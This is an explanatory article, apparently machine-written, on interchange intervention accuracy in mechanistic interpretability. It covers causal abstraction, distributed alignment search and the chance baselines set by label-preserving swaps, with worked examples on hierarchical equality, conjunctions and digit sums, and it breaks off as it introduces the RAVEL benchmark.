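# Label-preserving swaps and chance baselines in interchange intervention accuracy

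## What does interchange intervention accuracy measure?

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a score for claims about what happens inside a neural network. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies which algorithms trained networks carry out. Researchers can inspect a network's weights and internal activity, but these are long lists of numbers, and a network that answers every question correctly might reach its answers in many different ways. To test one possibility, a researcher can write it as an algorithm with named intermediate steps, then check whether changing the network's internal state has the same effect as changing the matching step of the algorithm. IIA is the share of these checks in which the result matches the algorithm's prediction.

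Interchange intervention accuracy is part of the theory of causal abstraction, which states when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a complicated one. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) set out the theory at length and credit the score to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) report in *Whose Effect Is It?* that it is now the usual score in the field. Benchmarks use it to rank methods for locating concepts inside language models.

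A small task called hierarchical equality, which psychologists have long used to test relational reasoning, can illustrate how the score works. The input is four objects, read as two pairs. The answer is True if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and False if they match within exactly one. With a letter for each object, AABB and ABCD are True, while ABCC and BBCD are False.

The obvious algorithm checks whether the first two objects are equal, whether the last two are equal, and then whether those two results agree. As a causal model, it has four input variables, an output, and two intermediate variables, "first pair equal" and "second pair equal", each True or False. Researchers call a hypothesised algorithm of this kind the *high-level model*.

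Perfect accuracy on the task does not show that a network computes "first pair equal" anywhere. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a rival algorithm that also solves the task perfectly. Its only intermediate variable holds the identity of the first object, and its final step does all the comparing. The two algorithms give the same output for every input, so their outputs can differ only when someone changes an intermediate value during the computation.

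### One swap, in the algorithm and in the network

In an *interchange intervention*, the experimenter alters a model's run on a *base input* by replacing an internal value with the corresponding value from its run on a *source input*. In *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, Geiger works through an example with BBCD as the base and ABCC as the source.

On the base input BBCD, the first pair is equal and the second is not, so the algorithm returns False. On the source input ABCC, the first pair is unequal and the second is equal, so it also returns False. Suppose we run the algorithm on BBCD again, but replace the value of "first pair equal" with its value from the source run, False. "Second pair equal" is still False, so the two values now match and the algorithm returns True. Because the algorithm is fully known, we can compute this output, called the *counterfactual label* of the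 base and source inputs. It is what the high-level model returns on the base input when the tested variable takes its value from the source input.

The tutorial uses a network with handwritten weights, so the right place to intervene is known. Each object is a pair of numbers, and the first layer has eight neurons. The first four encode the difference between the first two objects, with separate neurons for positive and negative differences, and the last four do the same for the last two objects. When two objects match, their four neurons are all zero.

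Write p for the sum of the first four neurons and q for the sum of the last four. The remaining layers compute

|p − q| − 0.999999 (p + q)

and the network answers False if the result is positive and True otherwise. When exactly one pair matches, one of the two sums is zero and the result is a tiny positive number. When both pairs match the result is zero, and when neither does it is negative.

The hypothesis is that the first four neurons play the part of "first pair equal". To test it, run the network on the source, record those four values, then run it on the base, write the recorded values into the same four neurons and let the computation carry on. Putting the tutorial's vectors through the weights by hand gives these numbers:

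| Run | First pair equal | Second pair equal | Algorithm's answer | Neurons 1–4 | Neurons 5–8 | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, BBCD | True | False | False | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.28, 1.23, 0 | False |
| Source, ABCC | False | True | False | 0.73, 0, 0, 0.40 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | False |
| Base after the swap | False | False | True | 0.73, 0, 0, 0.40 | 0, 0.28, 1.23, 0 | True |

After the swap, p is 1.13 and q is 1.51, the later layers compute about −2.26, and the network answers True, as the algorithm predicted. This pair is a fairly demanding test because neither input has the answer True on its own. The network therefore could not have answered True by ignoring the swap or by giving the answer it would have given on the source.

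One agreement is thin evidence, so experimenters repeat the swap over many pairs and count. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, define the score for a single variable in a way that amounts to this:

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[ n(b, s) = c(b, s) ]

D is the set of pairs (b, s) of a base b and a source s, |D| is the number of pairs, and the sum runs over all of them. The counterfactual label is c(b, s), and n(b, s) is the network's answer on b when the tested part of its state is set to the value it has on s. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the equality inside holds and 0 otherwise.

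With language models the "answer" is usually the single most likely next token, as Tanyel and Ayvaz note. The score therefore records whether the top answer was the predicted one, and loses how far the probabilities moved. (Work on language models often calls the swap itself *activation patching*.)

In their theory paper, Geiger and colleagues define IIA more generally, as an expected value over a probability distribution of interventions. This definition makes explicit that the same network and hypothesis can get different scores depending on the set of pairs D, which is easy to overlook in the simple average. They point out that in the extreme case where every source is identical to its base, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task.

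### Swapping a direction instead of a neuron

Trained networks need not be as tidy as the handwritten one. In the handwritten network, eight neurons hold four values about the first pair, u, and four values about the second pair, v. We could mix these values so that the neurons hold (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2 instead, and change the next layer's weights to undo the mixing, so that every answer stays the same.

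But the old swap no longer works, because the first four neurons now carry information about both pairs. Copying them from ABCC into BBCD also copies part of the second pair. By the same hand calculation, the later layers recover sums of −0.19 and 1.32 instead of 1.13 and 1.51, and the network answers False. A researcher who tested only groups of neurons would wrongly conclude that the network does not use "first pair equal". The variable has moved from four neurons to four directions spread across all eight neurons. Geiger and colleagues make the same point with a two-neuron network whose weights rotate its inputs by 20 degrees.

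Mixing of this sort is a rotation of the state, and rotations are reversible. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the method that they introduced in that paper, searches for a rotation that puts the variable back into a few coordinates of its own. For each pair it rotates the base state and the source state, replaces k coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state, and rotates the result back before the network carries on. Tanyel and Ayvaz write the whole operation in one line, here with slightly different symbols:

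h′ = h(b) + P Pᵀ (h(s) − h(b))

Here h(b) and h(s) are the states at the chosen location on the base run and the source run, each a list of n numbers, and h′ is the altered state that continues through the network. P is a matrix with n rows and k columns. Its columns have length one, are at right angles to each other, and span the subspace that the method swaps. Multiplying the difference h(s) − h(b) by the transpose Pᵀ gives k numbers, one for each direction, and multiplying those by P turns them back into a change to the full state. The part of the base state at right angles to the subspace does not change.

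If each column of P picks out one neuron, the formula is the plain neuron swap from the table. If k equals n, P Pᵀ is the identity matrix, so h′ equals h(s) and the operation copies the whole state.

DAS finds the rotation by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks. Its loss is cross-entropy on the counterfactual labels:

Loss = −Σ log π(b, s)

Here π(b, s) is the probability that the network assigns to the label c(b, s) when it runs on b with the altered state h′, and the sum is over the training pairs. Training changes only the rotation. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed, and the experimenter chooses the location and the size k beforehand.

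For hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network to solve the task perfectly, with random vectors as the objects. For each high-level model, they then generated 640,000 examples to train the rotation and 19,200 to test it, balanced across the two labels. They reported the best of three random seeds. When the high-level model had both equality variables, some swaps replaced both at once, each from a different source.

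When the group of neurons is fixed, IIA tests a guess made in advance. DAS instead uses training to choose, from infinitely many subspaces, one that tends to produce the wanted labels when swapped, and IIA then measures how often it does. Held-out pairs guard against a rotation that has merely memorised its training data, but not against the wanted labels being easy to produce for some other reason.

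### Perfect and partial scores

With only three possible objects, such as a triangle, a square and a pentagon, we can test every interchange intervention. There are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 base–source pairs for swapping one variable and 81³ = 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources for swapping both. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for this version of the task and supply code that verifies that it matches the algorithm.

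Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that if the network and the algorithm agree for every base and every source, the algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of the network. Each variable in the algorithm then has its own part of the network, and setting the variable has the same effect on the answer as setting that part. In the running example, the four neurons would hold the value of "first pair equal", and the rest of the network would use them as that value. A probe, which is a classifier trained to read a value off the network's state, cannot show that the network uses the value, because it can also find information that the network never uses.

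A swap only writes in values that some real input produces, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) slightly overstates the guarantee when it says that a perfect score for every variable indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and in the algorithm. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) accordingly treats "interchange abstraction" as weaker than constructive abstraction on arbitrary states.

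Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if arbitrarily complicated functions can replace the rotation in DAS, then under fairly weak assumptions any network maps perfectly onto any algorithm. A perfect score from an unrestricted search is therefore no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. The proof does not hold for linear maps such as the DAS rotation, so a perfect score with one is still some evidence about the network.

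Most experiments cannot test every pair, and the network would probably fail on some pairs if they could. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. For their 2021 study of a language task, Geiger and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples, which gave them a million ordered pairs to run. When the objects are arbitrary vectors, as in the trained equality network, the pairs cannot all be listed. Training is also approximate, and a network that makes some mistakes on its task is unlikely to mirror an algorithm that makes none. A single failed pair refutes exact abstraction, but the proportion of sampled pairs that pass can distinguish a hypothesis that nearly always holds from one that rarely does. Researchers have come to read that proportion as a degree of faithfulness.

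Intermediate scores are hard to interpret because they can arise in several ways. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a logic task whose answer has the form "(A and B) or C". At one location, DAS reached an IIA of about 0.78 for the final answer. The successful swaps came largely from inputs on which "A and B" is false. On those inputs the answer is C, so a feature that follows C alone matches the full answer. The network therefore held something at that location that coincides with the answer on part of the input space, rather than a noisy version of the answer itself.

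Li and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for a first reading of a score. A near-perfect score suggests that the hypothesis may be adequate, a score at chance suggests that the location is uninformative, and anything in between needs further investigation. Applying the rule requires knowing the chance score, and the natural guess for a task with two answers is one half.

That guess may be far off. If the base is still BBCD but the source is AABB, the first pair matches in both inputs, so the algorithm predicts that the swap leaves the answer at False. A patch that does nothing to the network therefore gets this example right. The number of such examples in a test set depends on how it was sampled. So before a score of 0.6 or 0.8 can count as evidence for a hypothesis, we need to know what an intervention would score if it carried no information about the variable.

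## How can an intervention that changes nothing score well?

The second layer of the handwritten network for hierarchical equality has eight neurons, and in Geiger's formula the last four are zero on every input. Suppose a researcher guesses that these four neurons store "first pair equal". The guess is false, because neurons that are always zero carry no information about the input. Every swap replaces zeros with zeros, so the network's answer doesn't change. But the swap still counts as a success whenever the algorithm predicts that the answer will stay the same.

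A *null intervention* is one that leaves the network's output on the base input unchanged. Swapping dead neurons is one way to get this result, but DAS can also produce it if the subspace it swaps lies in directions that have no effect on later layers.

### Splitting the score in two

Write m(b) for the high-level model's ordinary output on the base input. A pair is *label-preserving* if its counterfactual label c(b, s) equals m(b), and *label-changing* if it does not. (In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues called label-changing pairs "impactful".) Let q be the share of label-changing pairs in the test set. IIA is a plain average over pairs, so it splits into two parts:

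IIA = (1 − q) × (accuracy on label-preserving pairs) + q × (accuracy on label-changing pairs)

Now apply a null intervention to a network that solves the task perfectly. The network always answers m(b), which is right on every label-preserving pair and wrong on every label-changing pair. The two accuracies are 1 and 0, so

null score = 1 − q

For an accurate network, the score of an intervention that changes nothing depends only on the high-level model and how the experimenter sampled the pairs, so the experimenter can calculate it before running any interventions.

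The credit is unearned because swapping even the right neurons may change nothing on a label-preserving pair. With BBCD as the base and AABB as the source, the four first-layer neurons that encode "first pair equal" are all 0 on both inputs. Swapping them replaces zeros with zeros, just as swapping dead neurons would, so the result on this pair can't distinguish the right neurons from dead ones.

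The same split appears in other tests of counterfactual prediction. *CTE-Bench* (2026) asks language models to predict how a software service will respond after an intervention on it. Replaying the service without the intervention scores 100% on the scenarios where the intervention has no effect and 0% on the responses it changes. The benchmark reports the two accuracies separately, and its two models rank in a different order on each.

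If every pair is label-changing, q is 1 and the null score is zero, so a failed intervention gets a low score. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a subspace holds the carry into the tens or hundreds column of a four-digit arithmetic problem. In every pair the two carries differed, and the counterfactual answer differed from the original in exactly one digit. The researchers used a variant of DAS that also learns the subspace's size, which came to just over half of the dimensions in each of two versions of the model. On held-out problems, the swaps produced the exact counterfactual answer 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other.

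Those figures are too low to be mistaken for partial success. But if three quarters of the pairs had been label-preserving, and the patched models had answered all of those correctly, the same two interventions would have scored 75.4% and 78.1%.

### When the network makes mistakes

On a network that errs, a null intervention returns the network's own unpatched answer, n(b), which may be wrong. It scores a success whenever that answer happens to equal the counterfactual label:

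null score = P[ n(b) = c(b, s) ]

where the probability is over the pairs in the test set.

*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) includes a control that patches a multimodal language model with its own state, which should change nothing. The model kept its original answer on all 128 trials, but that answer was correct on only 112 of them. If all 128 had been label-preserving pairs, this null intervention would have scored 87.5% instead of 100%.

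Mistakes can also add to the null score. When a task has only two answers, a wrong answer on a label-changing pair is the counterfactual label, so the null intervention gets the pair right by accident. If the network has the same accuracy a on the base inputs of both kinds of pair, then

null score = (1 − q) a + q (1 − a)

With a = 0.9 and q = 0.25, the null score is 70%, compared with 75% for a perfect network. With the same a and q = 0.75, it is 30%, compared with 25%. At q = 0.5, the null score is 50% whatever the accuracy. When a task has many possible answers, a wrong answer rarely matches the counterfactual label, so the null score is close to (1 − q) a.

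These shortcuts fail if the network's mistakes cluster on the inputs where the swap changes the label, which may happen in practice. A safer approach is to measure the null score directly, by running the network on the base inputs without any patch and comparing its answers with the counterfactual labels. Even on a task with two labels, an intervention can score below one half. In *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, trained swaps in an untrained network scored only 0.36 to 0.39.

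### Three outputs that can agree

Descriptions of test sets often mention pairs with "the same output", which is ambiguous. Each pair involves three outputs: the base output m(b), the source output m(s) and the counterfactual label c(b, s). Any two of them can agree:

- The base and the source share an output if m(b) = m(s).
- The pair is label-preserving if c(b, s) = m(b).
- The swap hands over the source's answer if c(b, s) = m(s).

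The null score depends only on which pairs satisfy c(b, s) = m(b). Another trivial intervention, the *whole-state copy*, replaces the entire state at a location with the source's state. If everything that reaches the output passes through that location, the network then answers as it would on the source, so an accurate network passes exactly the pairs where c(b, s) = m(s).

In some experiments the counterfactual label is always the source's answer. On the tasks that Tanyel and Ayvaz use, the label is the source input's next token, so copying the whole state scores the same accuracy as the network has on the sources. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, and one of their high-level models has a single intermediate variable that holds the complete sum. Swapping that variable replaces the base's answer with the source's. When c(b, s) = m(s) on every pair, a pair is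 label-preserving exactly when the base and the source share an output.

This shortcut stops working when the swapped variable only partly determines the answer. In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues add three digits by first summing the first two. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the ordinary answers are 6 and 15. Replacing the base's sum of the first two digits with the source's gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A null intervention would leave the answer at 6 and a whole-state copy would make it 15, so neither would produce 12.

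*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) changes the vocabulary so that the base, source and counterfactual outputs all differ. The base prompt tells the model to answer in unrelated words such as "dog" and "cat", and the counterfactual output is the source's conclusion expressed in those words. The researchers chose only pairs whose counterfactual output differs from the base output, so a successful swap changes the answer, for example from "dog" to "cat". This selection rule excludes label-preserving pairs and is a different requirement from asking the base and the source to disagree.

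With only two possible answers, the three outputs cannot all differ. Either all of them agree, or exactly one of the three equalities holds.

### Hierarchical equality, case by case

For the trained network in his tutorial, Geiger generates inputs by choosing among the patterns ABCD, AABB, AACD and ABCC with equal probability. The two objects in each pair are therefore equal half the time, independently of the other pair. If we draw the base and the source independently in this way, they are equally likely to differ in neither equality relation, only the first, only the second, or both.

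Take BBCD as the base again, with "first pair equal" as the swapped variable. The base output is False.

| First relation | Second relation | Example source | Source output | Counterfactual label | Kind of pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | AACD | False | False | Label-preserving |
| Same | Different | AABB | True | False | Label-preserving |
| Different | Same | ABCD | True | True | Label-changing |
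| Different | Different | ABCC | False | True | Label-changing |

If the base's output is True, every value in the two output columns flips, and the last column stays the same. A swap changes the label exactly when the first relation differs between the base and the source, because the final step checks whether the two relations agree. So q is one half.

Here is how four trivial strategies do on an accurate network. "Always flip" gives the opposite of the base output, whatever the source is.

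| Strategy | Both relations same | Only second differs | Only first differs | Both differ | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Copy the whole state | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always flip | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Always answer True | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All four score 50% overall, but for different reasons. An IIA near 50% on this task could come from an intervention that does nothing or from one that overwrites everything.

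Some label-preserving pairs can still reveal an intervention that moves too much, though not one that moves nothing. When only the second relation differs, as with the source AABB, copying the whole state also copies the second relation and produces the wrong answer.

When the base and the source differ in both relations, as in the tutorial's swap of ABCC into BBCD, they share an output but the counterfactual label is the opposite. Doing nothing and copying everything therefore both fail. To get such a pair right other than by chance, an intervention has to transfer the first relation and leave the second unchanged.

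A researcher might try to remove easy pairs by discarding those whose base and source have the same output. On this task that is a mistake, because it throws away all the pairs in which both relations differ. It does not even lower the null score. The pairs that remain are those where exactly one relation differs, and half of them are label-preserving, so doing nothing still scores 50%. The rule is sound only where the counterfactual label is always the source's own answer. (The next section takes up filtering properly.)

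### Why balanced labels are not enough

Geiger and colleagues balanced the counterfactual labels for DAS, so always answering True scores 50%, but this balance does not determine what a null intervention scores. If we keep only the pairs where the first relation is the same in base and source, half the counterfactual labels are still True, but no swap changes the label, so doing nothing scores 100%.

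The null score also depends heavily on how the inputs are sampled. If the first pair is equal with probability p, the relation differs between base and source with probability q = 2p(1 − p). With p = 0.5, this gives the 50% above. In the version with three objects, p is 1/3 if we use every input, so q is 4/9. Of the 6,561 possible swaps of "first pair equal", 3,645 are label-preserving, so the null score is 55.6%.

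If the experimenter keeps the same algorithm and swapped variable but draws every object at random from a set of twenty, the first pair is equal only one time in twenty. Then q is 0.095, and an intervention that changes nothing scores 90.5%.

In the DAS tests that replace both relations at once, fair and independent relations make the counterfactual label a 50/50 draw that doesn't depend on the base, so the null score is also 50%.

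### A conjunction and a sum

For other algorithms, the null score can be far from one half even when the inputs are balanced. Geiger and colleagues introduce DAS with a simple algorithm that takes two booleans and returns True if both are True. Suppose each boolean is True half the time, independently of the other, and we swap the first one.

The label changes only if the first boolean differs between base and source and the second boolean of the base is True. If the second boolean is False, the answer is False whatever the first one is. Each condition holds half the time, so q is 1/4 and the null score is 75%. Copying the whole state also scores 75%, as does always answering False.

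There are only 16 base–source combinations, so we can check them all by hand, including on the two-neuron network from the previous section. Its hidden neurons are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, coded 1 for True and 0 for False. The network answers True if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. It gets all four inputs right.

Suppose we guess that h₁ holds the first boolean. This is wrong because h₁ mixes both inputs, as Geiger and colleagues show with a swap that fails. The other 15 combinations pass, so the IIA is still 93.75%. In the failed swap, the base is (False, True) and the source is (True, True). The algorithm predicts True, but the patched sum is only 0.94 + 0.60 = 1.54, so the network answers False. All 12 label-preserving combinations pass, but only 3 of the 4 label-changing ones do, so the IIA is 75% on the pairs where the swap should change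 the output. Rotating the two neurons by 20 degrees to undo the mixing raises both the overall IIA and the label-changing IIA to 100%.

The conjunction also shows why, for a network that makes mistakes, it is better to measure the null score than to calculate it from accuracy. A network that ignores the first boolean and repeats the second gets 75% of inputs right. The formula for evenly spread mistakes gives it a null score of 62.5%, but the true score is 75%, because all its mistakes fall on the base (False, True), where the label changes half the time. Doing nothing therefore scores as well on this network as on a perfect one, even though this network has no use for the first boolean that a swap could reveal.

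Now take the sum of three digits, with each digit equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 and the sum of the first two as the swapped variable. The label stays the same only if that sum is the same in base and source. There is one way to get a sum of 0, two ways to get 1, and so on up to ten ways to get 9, and then the numbers fall back to one way to get 18. The chance that two independent draws match is

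(1² + 2² + … + 9² + 10² + 9² + … + 2² + 1²) / 100² = 670 / 10,000 = 6.7%

An intervention that changes nothing scores 6.7%. Copying the whole state scores 10%, because it is right only when the third digits match. The best constant answer (13 or 14) scores 7.5%.

### What a score of 90% can mean

We can turn the decomposition around to ask what a reported IIA implies about the label-changing pairs. If the patched network gets every label-preserving pair right, then

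accuracy on label-changing pairs = (IIA − null score) / (1 − null score)

where the null score is 1 − q, its value for an accurate network. For the conjunction, an IIA of 90% gives (0.90 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 60%. An intervention could therefore reach 90% while failing on two in five of the pairs where the swap should change the answer.

For a given IIA, accuracy on label-changing pairs is lowest when all the failures are on those pairs, and higher if some are on label-preserving pairs. At the other extreme, an IIA of 90% on the conjunction could combine 100% on label-changing pairs with about 87% on label-preserving pairs. Both cases give the same overall score, so a paper that reports only IIA doesn't show whether the intervention often fails to change the label when it should or sometimes changes it when it shouldn't.

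| Algorithm | Swapped variable | Null score | Lowest possible accuracy on label-changing pairs at 90% IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three digits | Sum of first two | 6.7% | 89.3% |
| Hierarchical equality | First pair equal | 50% | 80% |
| Conjunction | First boolean | 75% | 60% |

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an analysis in which 70% of interchange interventions succeed is mostly right or could be completely misleading. The answer depends partly on the null score. They use numbers from 1 to 10 instead of 0 to 9, which does not affect the count, so the null score for the sum of the first two numbers is again 6.7%. An IIA of 70% then requires at least 68% on label-changing pairs. On the conjunction, an intervention that did nothing to an accurate network would score above 70%.

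Their second task is similar to the conjunction. GPT-2 small evaluates a logical expression that joins X and Y with "and" or "or", with optional negations, for a total of 64 possible inputs. Swapping in the value of X from another input changes the answer only if the two values differ and the other half of the expression does not already determine the result. Over all pairs of inputs, this again makes q one quarter and the null score 75%.

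Pîslar and colleagues measured how many inputs each hypothesis could cover while keeping IIA above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, every hypothesis covered all the inputs. For hypotheses that swap only X, an IIA of 0.8 can correspond to an accuracy as low as 20% on the label-changing pairs. The hypotheses differed in coverage only at stricter thresholds. When a perfect score was required, those that used a single variable for X's side of the expression covered at most half of the inputs.

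A hypothesis can have a low null score and still be uninformative. In Pîslar and colleagues' addition task, when the swapped variable is the whole sum, changing nothing scores only about 5.5%, and DAS reached 100% at every layer. But they call this high-level model trivial because it has no intermediate step between the inputs and the answer.

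## Which pairs should be filtered out, and what does filtering cost?

On an accurate network, a null intervention counts as correct only on label-preserving pairs, so the obvious remedy is to leave those pairs out. Geiger and colleagues did a version of this in their 2021 paper, but to find a subset of inputs on which the algorithm holds exactly rather than to compute an average.

Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences came from templates with many quantifiers, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. An algorithm can solve the task by comparing matching phrases in the two sentences and combining the results. One of its intermediate variables is the relation between the two object noun phrases (here, "bread" and "bread").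 They asked whether two trained networks store and use this relation. The networks were BERT, a pretrained language model, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word.

### A clique with one impactful edge

They sampled 1,000 inputs, all of which the network had answered correctly, and ran the swap for all one million ordered pairs. They called label-changing pairs "impactful."

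They then drew a graph with one point for each input and joined two points if the swap succeeded in both directions. A *clique* is a set of points that are all joined to each other. Every swap within a clique succeeds, so on those inputs the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network. They reported the size of the largest clique containing at least one impactful edge, at the best of dozens of candidate locations.

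For the object noun phrase, the largest such clique contained 38.3% of the inputs in BERT and 0.7% in the LSTM. BERT's cliques for the other variables ranged from 5.5% to 21.4% of the inputs.

Without the rule about impactful edges, an intervention that does nothing can produce a very large clique. In hierarchical equality, for example, suppose the swapped variable is whether the first pair is equal. If two inputs have the same value for this variable, an intervention that does nothing to an accurate network succeeds in both directions. So if half the inputs have an equal first pair, those inputs form a clique, and 50% of the sample would appear to support the hypothesis.

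The rule excludes this clique because an impactful edge requires a success on a pair whose label changes, and a null intervention can't succeed on such a pair. It returns the network's ordinary answer, which is correct for every input in the sample and so can't match a changed label. This argument only works if the sample is restricted to inputs the network answers correctly, because a wrong answer could match the counterfactual label by accident.

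But requiring only one impactful edge is a weak condition. A clique of 383 inputs has 73,153 edges, and all but one may be label-preserving. For example, if the algorithm is the conjunction of two booleans and we swap the first, a clique could contain one (True, True) input, one (False, False) input and 381 (True, False) inputs. The only swap that should change the label has (True, True) as its base and (False, False) as its source. An intervention that worked on this pair and did nothing on the other 146,305 ordered pairs would count as correct on the whole clique. BERT's clique may have many more impactful edges, but we can't tell how many from its size.

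The idea goes back to *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), in which Geiger, Richardson and Potts ran about seven million swaps in a BERT model. They found subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 inputs on which the model's output after every swap matched their algorithm's. They calculated that if swaps had a random effect on the output, the expected number of subsets larger than 20 would be below 10⁻⁸.

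However, a random effect differs from no effect. The algorithm determines the relation between two words, such as "plants" and "flowers", and reverses it if the sentence contains "not". Exactly half of the 2,678 inputs have each relation, because every word pair appears in both orders. On a network without mistakes, a null intervention would therefore give a subset of 1,339 inputs, far larger than any of the four subsets found. Each of those four subsets also included many swaps that changed the model's prediction, which is better evidence against a null intervention.

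In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues also mapped the success rate at each layer and word position, counting only swaps with a change in the output label. This measure is closer to today's filtered IIA.

### Choosing pairs before the swap

The simplest filter keeps only the label-changing pairs. The algorithm alone determines which pairs change the label, so the filter takes little compute and keeps the same pairs for every network.

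A second filter uses the network's unpatched answers. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) discard every example on which the network errs on the base input or on any of the source inputs used with it. A wrong answer on the base makes the null score unpredictable. If the answer on a source is wrong, the copied state may hold the wrong value, and the swap could then fail even at the right location. However, a correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct intermediate value. On hierarchical equality, a network that gets both relations wrong still gives the right final answer.

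The correctness filter can't replace the label filter, and using it alone can make the problem worse. The earlier network that ignores the first boolean of a conjunction and repeats the second is wrong only on (False, True). Dropping that input leaves three inputs and nine base–source pairs, only one of which is label-changing. The null score therefore rises from 75% to 8/9, or 88.9%.

Experimenters can build suitable pairs from the start instead of discarding unsuitable ones. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* uses pairs in which a successful swap must change the answer, for example from "dog" to "cat". It matches prompts by the answers the model actually gave, not the correct ones, so a null intervention scores zero even on prompts the model gets wrong.

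In Gemma-7B, swaps at the first 17 layers mostly left the original word in place, and their success rate was very low. At layers 18 to 20, the success rate reached at least 70% in nearly all settings. Filtering made this contrast much more obvious, because the early layers would have scored around 50% if half the pairs had been label-preserving.

Even when a swap changes the label, it may not separate two hypotheses. Mueller and colleagues test multiple-choice questions, where a model might store either the position of the right answer or its letter. Suppose both prompts letter their options A to D, and the right answer is fourth in the base and second in the source. Both hypotheses then predict B after the swap. If the source uses different letters, the position hypothesis still predicts B, but the letter hypothesis predicts the source's letter. Mueller and colleagues therefore include sources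 that change both the answer's position and the option letters, and warn that naive sampling can leave out crucial cases like this.

### Why the patched output can't be the filter

All of these filters rely on information available before the swap. It would be circular to filter on the swap's result instead, keeping only the pairs where the patched answer differs from the unpatched one.

Suppose a two-answer task has 1,000 pairs, of which 250 are label-changing. The intervention gets 150 of those 250 right and leaves every other answer unchanged, so its accuracy on label-changing pairs is 60%. If we keep only the pairs where the intervention changed the answer, we keep the 150 successes but drop the 100 failures, and the score rises to 100%.

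Discarding outputs that aren't permitted labels has a similar effect. When the in-context learning study swapped states on a news-topic task, the model sometimes produced other words, such as "science" where the label was "sci/tech". The study counted these cases as failures. Dropping them would have raised the score by removing pairs on which the intervention had not produced the target label.

*Vis2State* (2026) is an example of filtering in the correct order. Its system answers visual puzzles by running programs on a written description of the scene, so the interventions edit that description, not a network's activations. The researchers selected 200 questions from each of two datasets, all with correct original answers, and chose the edits without regard to whether they would succeed. They kept every incorrect result in the evaluation.

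The clique analysis selects inputs by their patched outputs, so the success rate inside a clique is 100% by construction. This is acceptable because the result is the size of the clique, not the accuracy within it.

### An intervention that always flips

The main objection to scoring only label-changing pairs is that, on a task with two answers, the counterfactual label is always the opposite of the base output. An intervention that always flips the answer therefore scores 100%, whatever the source contains.

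A swap could easily damage the state without transferring the variable, and the damage might often flip the answer. In a task with only two answers, every such flip counts as a success. The sum of three digits has 28 possible values, so a damaged state would rarely produce the right one.

This objection applies to the two-label tasks in the in-context learning study. An intervention that always replaced "dog" with "cat" and "cat" with "dog" would have scored 100%. The changed vocabulary rules out copying the source's answer, which would be "true" or "false", but it doesn't rule out flipping. The news-topic task is a better test for flipping because it has more than two labels.

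The best reply to the objection is to keep the label-preserving pairs and report them separately. Accuracy on label-changing pairs measures whether the intervention changes the answer when it should, and accuracy on label-preserving pairs measures its specificity, meaning whether it leaves the answer alone when it should. An intervention that always flips the answer scores 0% on the second measure. *Vis2State* reports 98.0% and 93.5% on answer-changing edits in its two datasets, and 100.0% and 98.5% on answer-preserving edits. Neither a null intervention nor constant flipping could produce those figures.

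The label-preserving pairs can also expose errors that are more subtle than flipping. On the label-changing pairs of the conjunction, the second boolean of the base is always True, so the counterfactual label is just the source's first boolean. An intervention that overwrites the final answer with that boolean, and ignores the second one entirely, gets them all right. Counting the 16 combinations by hand gives these scores:

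| Intervention on an accurate network | Label-changing (4) | Label-preserving (12) | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Always flips the answer | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Overwrites the answer with the source's first boolean | 100% | 66.7% | 75% |
| Transfers the first boolean correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third intervention fails when the second boolean of the base is False and the first boolean of the source is True. The network should still answer False, but it answers True. Only label-preserving pairs can reveal this mistake, so if they are filtered out, the score alone would not show whether the network stores the first boolean or its answer at this location.

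### Cause and Isolate scores in RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this separation. It tests whether an interpretability method can find the part of a language model's state that holds one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, but not the entity's other attributes.

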